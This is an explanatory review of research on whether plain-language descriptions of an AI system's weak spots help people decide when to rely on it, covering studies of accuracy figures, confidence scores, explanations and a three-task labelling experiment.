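# Describing AI system behaviour to users: do natural-language descriptions of what a model does improve human-AI collaboration?

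## What a behaviour description is and what it is meant to do

A behaviour description is a plain statement of how an AI system performs on a recognisable kind of case, such as "often wrong on very short reviews". It is meant to help people who work with the system decide when to follow each answer and when to overrule it. Researchers in human-AI interaction have run experiments on such descriptions since the early 2020s, mostly to find out whether reading them improves people's decisions.

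Suppose someone drafting an invitation in June 2025 asks a chatbot for the name of the German chancellor. The chatbot gives a name in one fluent sentence, which the person can copy into the invitation or spend a minute checking. Checking would have been wise, because some answers still named Olaf Scholz a month after Friedrich Merz took office, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a summary by the German public broadcaster DW of tests its journalists ran. Some also named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him. New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ (2025) reported that three of four assistants in the same international study named the wrong Pope.

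Knowing an overall accuracy figure beforehand might have helped the person. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union's own summary of the study, reports that journalists rated more than 3,000 answers and found major accuracy issues in a fifth of them. That figure gives readers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show which questions need more care, and few people will check every answer.

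The person could instead look through a dozen earlier questions, each with the chatbot's answer and a note on whether it was right. Examples are concrete, and people may learn things from them that nobody has put into words. But they have to work out alone what the wrong answers have in common, and someone who concludes that the chatbot is bad at German politics will check the wrong things. The person could also be given an explanation of the single answer, such as a link to a news article that calls Scholz the chancellor. The article may be genuine and the name still out of date.

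A behaviour description for the same chatbot might read "often names the previous holder of an office that has recently changed hands". This example is invented, but it fits the errors that DW and RNZ reported. A person who has read it will check the chatbot's answers about who is chancellor or Pope, but not its answer about the capital of Germany.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, introduced the term "behaviour description" and distinguished it from explanation. Work on explainable AI tries to show why a system produced a particular output, whereas a behaviour description states what the system tends to output, whatever the reason. One of their examples is a spam filter that wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. A developer can write such a description without knowing how the model works, by choosing a subgroup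 (a set of cases that share a feature) and counting the errors on it. Because the description covers a group, it gives only a probability of error for any single marketing email. An explanation addresses the individual email, but the user still has to judge whether a plausible reason is a good one. A designer can show users both a description and an explanation.

### Reliance, trust and team accuracy

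An example from *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) makes the rest of the vocabulary easier to follow. A hospital program predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. It recommends for or against giving a patient a place in a costly outpatient scheme, and a doctor makes the final decision.

The doctor's mental model is a set of working beliefs about when the program is right and when it is wrong. A belief such as "it misjudges young patients with low blood pressure" is part of that model, whether or not it is true. Reliance means adopting the program's answer, as when the doctor enrols a patient because the program recommended it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that reliance is something people do, while trust is a state of mind, and that the two don't always match because people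 also rely on a system to save time or effort. A doctor may report little trust in the program on a questionnaire and still follow its recommendation at the end of a long shift.

Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. Under-reliance is rejecting the system's advice when it is right, as when the doctor overrules a correct recommendation after seeing the program fail last week. Trust calibration means matching a person's trust or reliance to the system's actual reliability, case by case. For example, the doctor learns to double-check the program on young patients with low blood pressure and to follow it elsewhere.

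Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with the system's help. A doctor who gets 85 of 100 patients right with a program's advice has a team accuracy of 85%. If the doctor alone would have got 78 right and the program alone 80, the pair has also reached complementarity, which means doing better than either one separately. If the pair had got 79 right, it would not have reached complementarity, because the doctor would have gained a little from the program but following the program every time would have been more accurate. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property of a team on a given task and dataset, and distinguishes it from reliance. A team that exchanges information can arrive at an answer that neither member first proposed.

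People who are less accurate than an AI system overall can still complement it by handling the cases they judge better than it does. In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI system judged whether 1,918 sentences written by the Gemini chatbot were accurate. The system was right on 87.7% of them, while individual human raters averaged 75.1% and a majority vote among them reached 80.6%. The researchers then kept the system's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human vote on the remaining 280 sentences. On those, the system was right only 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%, so accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when the raters could also see search results and evidence that the system had gathered. The study used a confidence threshold to choose which cases people decided, whereas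 a user with a behaviour description has to choose them without one.

### Errors that people can learn

Whether users can do so depends partly on the system. Bansal and colleagues use the term "error boundary" for the division between inputs the system gets right and inputs it gets wrong. A user's mental model is a guess at that boundary, based on the features the user can see. They expected two properties of the boundary to matter. It is parsimonious if a short formula captures it. For example, "young with low blood pressure" is simpler than "young with low blood pressure, or old with high". It is stochastic if the formula separates errors from successes only imperfectly, so that the system is sometimes right about young patients with low blood pressure.

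They tested this with a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers had to decide whether each object on an assembly line was defective. An AI system named Marvin made a recommendation, which workers could accept, or they could press a "compute" button that gave the right answer but earned them nothing. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. The rule for what counted as defective was random, so skill at spotting defects didn't help, and workers could earn money only by learning where Marvin went wrong. If p is the chance that Marvin is right about an object, accepting earns 4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents on average, which is positive only when p is above 80%. Each condition had 25 workers. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter as spam, which probably removed some honest slow learners and makes the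 learning look a little better than it was.

Workers learned over the rounds, and their earnings moved closer to those of an ideal player who knew Marvin's errors in advance. One worker's record shows how indirect this learning could be. Marvin failed on small circles. The worker first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned to overrule it on those too, made another mistake on a small red one, and only after about 45 rounds concluded that colour made no difference. The description "wrong on small circles" would have told the worker all of this at the start.

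Teams scored higher when Marvin's mistakes followed a simpler rule, based on one pair of features (red and square, for example) rather than two pairs (red and square, or small and circle). Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose, since workers then had more possible rules to search through.

Predictability mattered at least as much. In three conditions, Marvin made no errors outside the formula and erred on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted it. The share of workers who made the best choice rose towards 100% over time in all three, although the 70% condition had more rounds in which fewer than half of the workers trusted Marvin when it was right. In a fourth condition, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the formula and 15% of the rest, and the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to half throughout. The payoffs may partly explain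 this. By the arithmetic above, a worker who knew the fourth pattern perfectly would have earned about one cent per accepted object, compared with four when Marvin made no errors outside the formula, so there was much less to gain from learning it.

The experiment by Bansal and colleagues provides the main theoretical ground for behaviour descriptions, although no participant received one. Teams working with equally accurate systems can perform well or badly depending on the pattern of the system's errors, and people who have to learn that pattern by trial and error make mistakes in the process. Bansal and colleagues called explaining the error boundary a promising direction. Their results also suggest that descriptions are limited when a system's errors follow no short rule, because the writer must then choose between a long description that users forget and a short one that is often false.

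### How people and AI systems do together

The need for some kind of help in working with AI is well documented. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, of the AI system alone and of the two combined. The effect sizes are Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no complementarity. By the usual conventions this loss is small, and it varied a great deal between experiments.

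Much of the variation in results was associated with whether people or the system were better at the task. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the system alone when the system was better (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on their own opinion. Giving users the system's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, which is one reason to try a different kind of information.

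Most of those systems were older, non-generative AI. The same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) has since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search and code the literature. The results, from 1,955 effect sizes in 420 papers, were similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few of the experiments measured the AI alone. Its confidence interval overlaps with the earlier one, so it is not evidence that the loss has grown. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but that analysis was exploratory and cannot show cause.

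The losses call for some caution because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether a decision had been right. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition. Conditions with feedback tended towards a gain over the better of the human or the AI alone (g = 0.12), and conditions without it tended towards a loss (g = −0.17), though neither estimate is clearly different from zero. Bansal's workers learned Marvin's weak spots because the game scored every choice. Most participants in the pooled experiments had no such feedback, and the person with the invitation may never find out that the name was wrong. People who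 cannot learn from experience when a system fails have to be told.

### From a sentence to a better decision

A behaviour description can improve decisions only if the system's errors form a pattern, the description of that pattern is true, and the user recognises a case that fits it, acts on the warning, and has a better answer than the system's.

A little arithmetic shows how these depend on each other. Suppose that users otherwise follow the system, and overrule it only on cases that the description covers. Their gain in accuracy over always following the system is then

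gain = s × r × (h − a),

where s is the share of all cases that fall in the subgroup, r the share of those on which users overrule the system, h the users' own accuracy there and a the system's. The sorting by confidence in Jain and colleagues' study fits the formula. The 280 sentences were 14.6% of the set, people decided all of them, and they were 10.8 percentage points more accurate on them than the system, which comes to 1.6 points, exactly the rise from 87.7% to 89.3%. Because the terms multiply, a failure at any one of them brings the gain to nothing.

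There may be no useful pattern to describe. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model's errors could be scattered over many small types, too numerous to remember and too specific to be of much use. In the formula, s would then be tiny for any sentence anyone could write. The description may also miss a pattern that does exist, which can easily happen when software writes the descriptions. Users then overrule the system on cases where a is high.

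The value of r depends on whether users recognise a case that the description covers and whether they then act on the warning. A description such as "fewer than 50 words" is easy to check, while "questions that need several steps of reasoning" requires more judgement. Some users will recognise the case and still accept the answer, because they are in a hurry or because it looks right. Users who apply a warning too broadly will also overrule the system on cases outside the subgroup, a loss that the formula leaves out.

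The remaining term, h, has little to do with the description's wording. Stringham and colleagues note that a person may correctly judge that a model shouldn't be relied on for a problem and still be unable to solve it. Cabrera and colleagues found that the benefit depends on whether people can correct an error once they know of it. Someone who doubts a model's answer about who the German chancellor is can look it up in a minute. But a patient who learns that a symptom checker is often wrong about rashes still doesn't know what the rash is.

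## What users do with accuracy figures, confidence scores and explanations

A developer who wants to help users decide when to follow a system has easier options than describing its behaviour. The easiest is to give the system's overall accuracy, which most developers have already measured and can state in one line. The developer can also attach information to each answer, such as a confidence score, an explanation or a list of sources. Finding and checking a failure pattern to describe is worthwhile only if the description helps users in ways these options don't.

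### Stated and observed accuracy

People respond to accuracy figures, but only a little. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked Mechanical Turk workers about forty real speed dates. For each date, a worker read about the two people, including how one had rated the other, and predicted whether the rater wanted a second meeting. The worker then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their own. After twenty dates, a screen showed the worker's and the model's accuracy so far.

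The first experiment had 1,994 workers. Some read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and the others read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions and, halfway through, a screen giving the model's accuracy as 80%. The stated figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies that made the same predictions for these forty dates.

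Yin and colleagues measured reliance in two ways. The agreement fraction is the share of a worker's final predictions that match the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements with the model in which the worker changed to the model's prediction. Switching is better evidence of reliance, since a worker can agree with a model while ignoring it.

Before the halfway screen, the stated figure accounted for 3.6% of the variation in how often workers agreed with the model and 6.1% of the variation in how often they switched. Nearly all of the difference was between workers who had read 90% or 95% and everyone else, so a figure of 70% had about the same effect as no figure. Most workers would have done better to follow the model more often, since only 3.4% matched or beat its accuracy over the first twenty dates. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable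 difference to how often they followed it. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), a follow-up study, reported agreement of about 75% with a low figure or none and about 80% with a high one.

After the halfway screen, the stated figure still had an effect, but it accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in agreement and 1.4% in switching. Workers in every group agreed with the model more than before, even those who had been told it was 95% accurate and then saw 80%. Most had just learned that the model was better at the task than they were, and an exploratory analysis suggests that they were comparing its performance with their own rather than with its stated accuracy.

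The other two experiments varied how well the model did in the first half. In one, 757 workers read a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%. This figure still affected their reliance after they saw the model score 100%, but had no detectable effect after they saw it score 55%. In the other, 1,042 workers read 50% or 90% and then saw the model score 55%, 80% or 100%. Everyone then saw the same predictions for the remaining dates. Workers relied more on a model that had scored better, whichever figure they had read. The stated figure also affected reliance, this time even after a score of 55%, perhaps because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

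Users are right to give weight to their own experience when a system may meet cases unlike those its developers tested. But twenty cases is a small sample. A system that is right 80% of the time will, by chance, get fourteen or fewer out of twenty right about one time in five, and a user who sees that result may give up on a good system.

### Explaining the figure

People might make little use of an accuracy figure because they don't understand it. In one study, He and colleagues tested this by explaining the figure with an analogy to something familiar. They recruited 281 people online through Prolific to approve or reject ten loan applications based on details such as income and credit history. Participants made a decision, saw the system's recommendation and decided again. One group saw only the recommendation, while another also read that the system was 75% accurate. The rest read the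 figure along with an analogy, which compared the system's reliability to the accuracy of five-day weather forecasts, the effectiveness of the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

Neither the figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often people agreed with the system or switched to its answer. Final accuracy averaged 54% with the recommendation alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with an analogy. The drop in the analogy group was statistically significant, at roughly half a standard deviation. The system was right on seven of the ten applications, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%. In a pilot, twenty people without advice scored 43%.

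He and colleagues suspect that participants overrated their own skill at judging loans, and that the analogies made following the system feel riskier than it was. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't ask participants to rate their own performance. In a follow-up study, 248 people each worked with all three analogies. Their familiarity with French train punctuality averaged 1.7 on a six-point scale, compared with 5.1 for weather forecasts, yet they relied on the system equally with both analogies. Everyone in the follow-up saw analogies, so it could not show whether the loss of accuracy would recur.

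The 75% figure had no effect, which is consistent with the speed-dating results, where a figure of 70% had no more effect than giving no figure. This doesn't show that people would ignore a figure of 95%. The pattern of participants' mistakes raises more doubt about accuracy figures in general. About half came from following the system when it was wrong, and the other half from rejecting it when it was right. A higher figure might have reduced the second kind, but it would have added to the first by encouraging people to follow the system in all cases.

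### Disclosing that a system is poor

A low figure can at least serve as a warning. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Each of 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI system's guesses and could switch to them. The system was based on the language model GPT-4 and had been right on 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers chose sets of five on which it had been right once, twice or three times, so its accuracy was 20%, 40% or 60%.

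About half of the participants learned this score before deciding whether to switch. For example, they read that the AI had identified the right person in one of the five transcripts. This is better information than users normally get, because it describes the cases they are deciding. An ordinary accuracy figure comes from other cases and may not hold for these.

| AI's accuracy on the five transcripts | Switched to the AI's guess, score hidden | Switched, score disclosed | Final accuracy, score hidden | Final accuracy, score disclosed |
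|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

When the score was hidden, people switched about equally often however accurate the AI was. Showing the score reduced switching when it was 20% or 40% but made no significant difference when it was 60%, probably because participants who didn't know the score already expected the AI to get about 60% right.

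The benefit for accuracy is less clear. Disclosure made a significant difference to final accuracy only for the 40% system. With the 20% system, participants who didn't know its score ended up five percentage points below their own first guesses, while those who knew the score ended up level with theirs. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure prevented the loss, but both groups finished at almost the same accuracy. The groups differed because the informed participants had made worse first guesses, before seeing the AI's.

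Participants also left much of the information unused. When the AI was right on 20% of transcripts, the truthful contestant was one of the two it didn't choose in the other 80%. Participants could therefore have expected to score 40% by always rejecting the AI's choice and picking one of the other two at random, but those who knew its accuracy scored 25%. Copying every guess from the 60% system would have given them a score of 60%, but informed participants scored 46%. Some may not have worked out what the accuracy figure meant for their choices, and others may have trusted their own reading of the transcripts too much.

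### Two systems with the same accuracy

Even someone who made perfect use of an accuracy figure would not know which kinds of case the system gets wrong. Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 cases and get 900 right. The first is wrong on 10% of every kind of case the user can recognise. The second is wrong on all 100 cases of one recognisable kind and right on all the others. The user, working alone, is right on 80% of cases of any kind.

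With the first system, the user's best option is to follow every answer, which gives a team accuracy of 90%. With the second, the user should follow the system on 900 cases and decide the other 100 alone, which gives 900 + 80 = 980 correct decisions, or 98%. The formula from the previous section gives the gain as 0.1 × 1 × (0.8 − 0) = 0.08, or eight percentage points.

Both systems are 90% accurate, and a user who knows only that cannot tell which of them to overrule or when. A user who took the figure to mean that one answer in ten should be overruled, and picked those answers at random, would be right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89% of the time with either system, which is worse than never overruling. Knowing where the errors are matters just as much to someone who has time to look up 100 answers. With the second system, checking 100 random answers will find ten errors on average, while checking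 the right 100 will find all of the system's errors.

Real errors rarely all fall in one group. If only half of the second system's errors fell in the weak group, the system would be right on 50 of those 100 cases, and the gain from overruling it there would shrink to three percentage points. If only 20 of its errors fell there, it would be right on 80 of the 100, the same as the user, so the user would gain nothing by overruling it, even though its error rate on those cases would be twice its average.

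### Confidence scores

A confidence score can differ from answer to answer, so it could in principle separate the second system's weak cases from the rest. Jain and colleagues used such scores to decide which sentences to send to people, and accuracy rose. A user who sees a score next to an answer has to interpret it and hope that it is calibrated, meaning that answers marked 70% are right about 70% of the time.

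Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied what happens when an AI system's confidence scores don't match its accuracy. Participants looked at photographs of cities and chose which of three cities each one showed. They then saw an AI system's suggestion with a percentage confidence score and made a final choice. The system was right 70% of the time for every group. Its confidence scores averaged 70% for one group of 42 people, 80% for another and 60% for a third.

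Participants followed the scores they saw. They adopted 57% of the suggestions from the calibrated system, 70% from the overconfident one and 40% from the underconfident one. Compared with the calibrated group, they adopted wrong advice 13 percentage points more often with the overconfident system and rejected right advice 10 points more often with the underconfident one. All three groups improved on their first answers, with accuracy rising by 11.9 points with the calibrated system, 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one.

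Few people noticed that the confidence scores were too high or too low, although they had completed practice tasks with the system beforehand. Only 11 of the 42 who used the overconfident system recognised it as overconfident, and 12 of the 42 who used the underconfident system recognised it as underconfident. Most thought the scores were about right. The three groups also reported similar trust in the system, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the differences in what they did.

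In a second experiment with another 126 people, participants practised with feedback on every answer, and the researchers told them if the system was overconfident or underconfident. Around three quarters now recognised the problem. They followed the overconfident system's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected more of its right advice, and their overall results did not improve significantly. Those who learned that the system was underconfident reported trusting its predictions less than people in the first experiment who had received no such help, even though the predictions deserved more trust than the scores suggested.

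The comparison is between two separate experiments, so some of the difference may come from differences between the participants. Still, it suggests a risk for behaviour descriptions too, since a true statement about one flaw in a system can lower people's trust in everything the system does.

Li and colleagues counted a system as calibrated if its average confidence matched its accuracy, which is a weak requirement. A system that was right 70% of the time and gave every answer a confidence of 70% would meet it, but its scores would be no more useful for choosing between cases than a single accuracy figure. To help with the two systems above, a score has to be lower on the cases where errors are more common.

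### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives users something they can check themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations across the older experiments, but more recent work suggests that whether they help depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of support on visual puzzles and verbal logic.

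The visual puzzles were Raven's matrices, in which a person works out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In a first study, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the answer. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence stayed flat when they saw the AI's answer but rose after they saw the explanation. Participants had read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, but their own accuracy stayed far below that.

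The next study split 100 people evenly across five conditions and gave each person ten hard puzzles. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six of the ten. People alone scored 24.6%. With the AI's answer they scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probabilities for each option made no significant difference.

Gains like these can come from following the AI more often. Schoeffer shows in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that blind adherence can raise accuracy even when people get no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Someone who can solve only 25% of the puzzles will score 60% by copying a system that solves 60%. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues also reported error recovery, which is how often people rejected a wrong AI answer and found the right one. It was 16.2% with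 written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. The differences between conditions fell just short of statistical significance, and the explanations and probabilities came from different AI models, so the form of support may not be the only cause.

People did not use all the useful information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues later calculated how accurate the answers would have been if software had kept the AI's answer whenever its top option was far enough ahead of the second, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the same probabilities. The rule would probably do slightly worse on new puzzles, because it was devised after the fact.

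The results were quite different on verbal logic. Another 80 people each answered ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, again with an AI that was right on six of them.

| Support on the LSAT questions | Final accuracy | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With the AI's written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
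| With an expert's written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

People who saw the AI's written explanations were better at both accepting its right answers and correcting its wrong ones, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own 60% accuracy. No group worked without the AI, so we can't tell whether the result was complementarity. The results plausibly differed from those on the puzzles because readers can compare a verbal argument with the text of an LSAT question line by line, which is harder to do with a paragraph about a grid of shapes. Cohen and colleagues didn't test this, and with twenty people per condition the size of the advantage is uncertain. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

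Explanations seem riskier for questions of fact. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. These people relied more on answers with supporting details, looked for sources, and became suspicious when the chatbot contradicted itself. The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 participants answered difficult questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources.

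Explanations made people more likely to rely on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. Both explanations and sources made participants more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which is a drawback when the answer is wrong.

Participants relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contained a contradiction (for example, that Paris had hosted three Games and Tokyo two, so Tokyo was ahead) than when it had no explanation. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the finding rests on very few questions. The benefit also depends on the explanation happening to contain a contradiction. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer with a consistent explanation, the user lacks that clue and is likely to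 be more convinced than if there had been no explanation.

Sources seem the safer aid for factual questions, provided that people open them and that they are correct and up to date.

None of these aids shows users in advance which kinds of case are risky. The accuracy figure covers all cases together, and confidence scores and explanations appear only with the answer. Yin and colleagues suggested that developers provide a summary of the model's training and test data, so that users could work out where the stated accuracy was likely to hold. Users would still have to infer the weak spots from the summary, but a developer who has measured accuracy on separate subgroups could spare them that step by stating the results in words.

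## Sentences about weak spots: the three-task experiment of 2023

Cabrera and colleagues tested whether such sentences help by having 225 Mechanical Turk workers label hotel reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's answers, and some saw both the answers and descriptions of the system's weak spots. On two of the three tasks, workers with descriptions were more accurate than workers without AI. There is weaker evidence that they were more accurate than workers who saw only the AI's answers. This second comparison matters most to a developer who already has a system and is deciding whether to describe it.

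### Why not just fix the failures?

Repairing a system that fails on short reviews would make a description of that failure unnecessary, but Cabrera and colleagues argue that repairs are often slow or risky. A neural network has no faulty line of code to correct. They cite interviews with practitioners who fixed one problem and then found the model failing in unrelated ways, and another study in which practitioners put off updates for fear of this. New training data is expensive, and the right examples, such as images from all over the world or recordings of different accents, can be hard to find. Language models of the time also failed basic tests of logic that developers had known about for years.

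The paper also contrasts machine-learning models with ordinary software. The designer of an ordinary program decides what it should do and can tell users. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, so its developers have to run tests to find out what it does. These tests reveal failures that users don't know about, and developers can describe those failures to users while they work on fixing them.

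Cabrera and colleagues also suggest issuing new descriptions with each update, because an update can make what users have learned about the model out of date. Someone used to overruling the old model on short reviews may keep doing so after the new one has improved. But updates also make descriptions harder to maintain, because someone has to measure the subgroups again each time. If a description stays in place after the failure is fixed, it will lead users to overrule correct answers.

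### Actionable, simple and significant

Cabrera and colleagues used earlier research to derive three principles for writing descriptions. A description should be actionable, meaning that it helps the user decide whether and how to override the system. It should be simple, so that people can remember it. They based this principle on Bansal and colleagues' finding that people work better with systems whose errors follow a short rule, and on a study in which people who saw more details of a model became worse at spotting its mistakes. It should also be significant, covering only failures that are common or have serious consequences, because people start to ignore constant warnings.

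The "how" in the first principle helps users correct errors as well as spot them. In one of the paper's examples, an image-captioning system often describes mountain climbing as skiing. A user who reads this knows to be suspicious when a caption mentions skiing, and knows that the right answer is probably mountain climbing. A user who read "often wrong on images with low exposure" would know only when to be suspicious. The experiment used descriptions written to follow the principles and did not compare them with descriptions that broke them, so the principles are reasonable advice but the experiment did not test them.

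### The design

Each worker did one of three tasks in one of three conditions: without AI, with the AI's answers, or with the answers and descriptions. This gave nine groups of 25 people. Everyone labelled 30 cases, 20 from the whole dataset and five from each of two weak subgroups.

| Task | First weak subgroup (AI right on 2 of 5) | Second weak subgroup (AI right on 1 of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews: genuine or fake | Under 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
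| Satellite images: ten kinds of scene | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds: ten species | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The researchers made up the AI's answers in advance, without using a real system, so that every worker would see the same number of errors. They chose the weak subgroups from published research on where such models tend to fail, except in the bird task, where they chose species because they look alike. The simulated AI was wrong on one of the 20 ordinary cases, three of the five in the first weak subgroup and four of the five in the second, so it was right on 22 of 30, or 73.3%.

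Workers with AI were told, falsely, that it was 90% accurate. The researchers wanted them to think it worth using, and a session with a true accuracy of 90% and two such weak subgroups would have taken too long. They argue that the false figure could not affect the comparison between the two AI conditions because both groups read it, but it may have affected the groups differently. A worker who had only the answers and noticed several mistakes could conclude that the figure was wrong and stop trusting the AI, whereas a worker with descriptions saw a warning with most of the mistakes. If so, the false figure made descriptions look better than they would have with a true figure.

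Each description was a sentence giving a statistic about the model's performance on a subgroup of cases. In the review task they read like "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", and in the image tasks like "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time". The interface showed each description beside a case that belonged to the subgroup, so workers did not have to learn the descriptions beforehand, count exclamation marks or decide whether a photograph showed the right sort of bird.

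The experiment therefore tests whether people act well on a warning in front of them. This also makes the descriptions rather similar to confidence scores. As quoted, the sentence about reviews doesn't name the feature that makes the review risky, so a worker would learn about as much from "confidence: 20%". The experiment had no comparison group that saw such scores or a plain "check this one", so it doesn't show whether the description itself made a difference.

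Matching warnings to images was also easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers knew which pictures showed woodpeckers. A real system would have to rely on its own answer. If it mistook one woodpecker for the other, the warning would still appear, since either answer would trigger it, but if it mistook a woodpecker for another kind of bird, the warning would not appear.

Workers earned $2 for about 15 minutes, with no bonus for accuracy. Cabrera and colleagues excluded 13 people who failed an attention check and three who scored below 10%. That should leave 209, but their reported statistics imply 205, and they don't explain the difference. Either way, each of the nine groups had about 23 people.

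### What the descriptions were worth to an ideal user

Since the number of errors was fixed, we can work out what different ways of using the AI would have scored. A worker who accepted every answer would have got 19 + 2 + 1 = 22 of 30 right. A worker who accepted the AI's answers on the ordinary cases and ignored them in the weak subgroups would have scored

19 + 10h,

where h is the worker's own accuracy on those ten cases. This is better than 22 whenever h is above 30%. On the review task, workers without AI were right 56% of the time. If they were equally good on the weak reviews, ignoring the AI there would have given 24.6 on average.

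The review task allowed an even better strategy. It has only two possible answers, so when the AI is right on 20% of a subgroup, the opposite answer is right on 80% of it. A worker who accepted the unmarked answers and reversed the marked ones could expect to get 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of 30 right, or 87%, without reading any reviews.

This also makes it harder to see why developers don't fix the failures. Software that can count exclamation marks to show a warning can use the same count to reverse the answer, without retraining. The practical difficulties that Cabrera and colleagues list don't apply to this fix. Their argument is stronger for milder weak spots, which are probably more common. If a system were right on 65% of short reviews, reversing its answers would make it less accurate, and overruling it would help only people who judge those reviews correctly more than 65% of the time. Workers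 who score 56% would do better to ignore the warning.

The possible gain in accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. In the experiment, one case in three came from a weak subgroup, so reversing the AI's answer in every such case would raise accuracy by four cases in 30, or 13 percentage points. With the same error rates, a system that was 90% accurate overall would have only about one such case in 13. In that more realistic mix, the same strategy would raise accuracy by about three points.

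### Accuracy on the three tasks

For each task, Cabrera and colleagues first used an analysis of variance to test whether average accuracy differed among the three conditions. The resulting statistic, F, is larger when the differences between the averages are larger relative to the variation between individual workers. The researchers then compared the conditions in pairs, correcting for multiple comparisons.

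| Task | Difference among the three conditions | Descriptions compared with no AI | Descriptions compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | F(2, 64) = 9.18, p < 0.001 | Higher by 6 to 22 points (95% interval), p < 0.001 | Not significant |
| Satellite images | F(2, 67) = 0.63, p = 0.534 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Birds | F(2, 65) = 3.98, p = 0.023 | Higher by 0 to 16 points (95% interval), p = 0.048 | Not significant |

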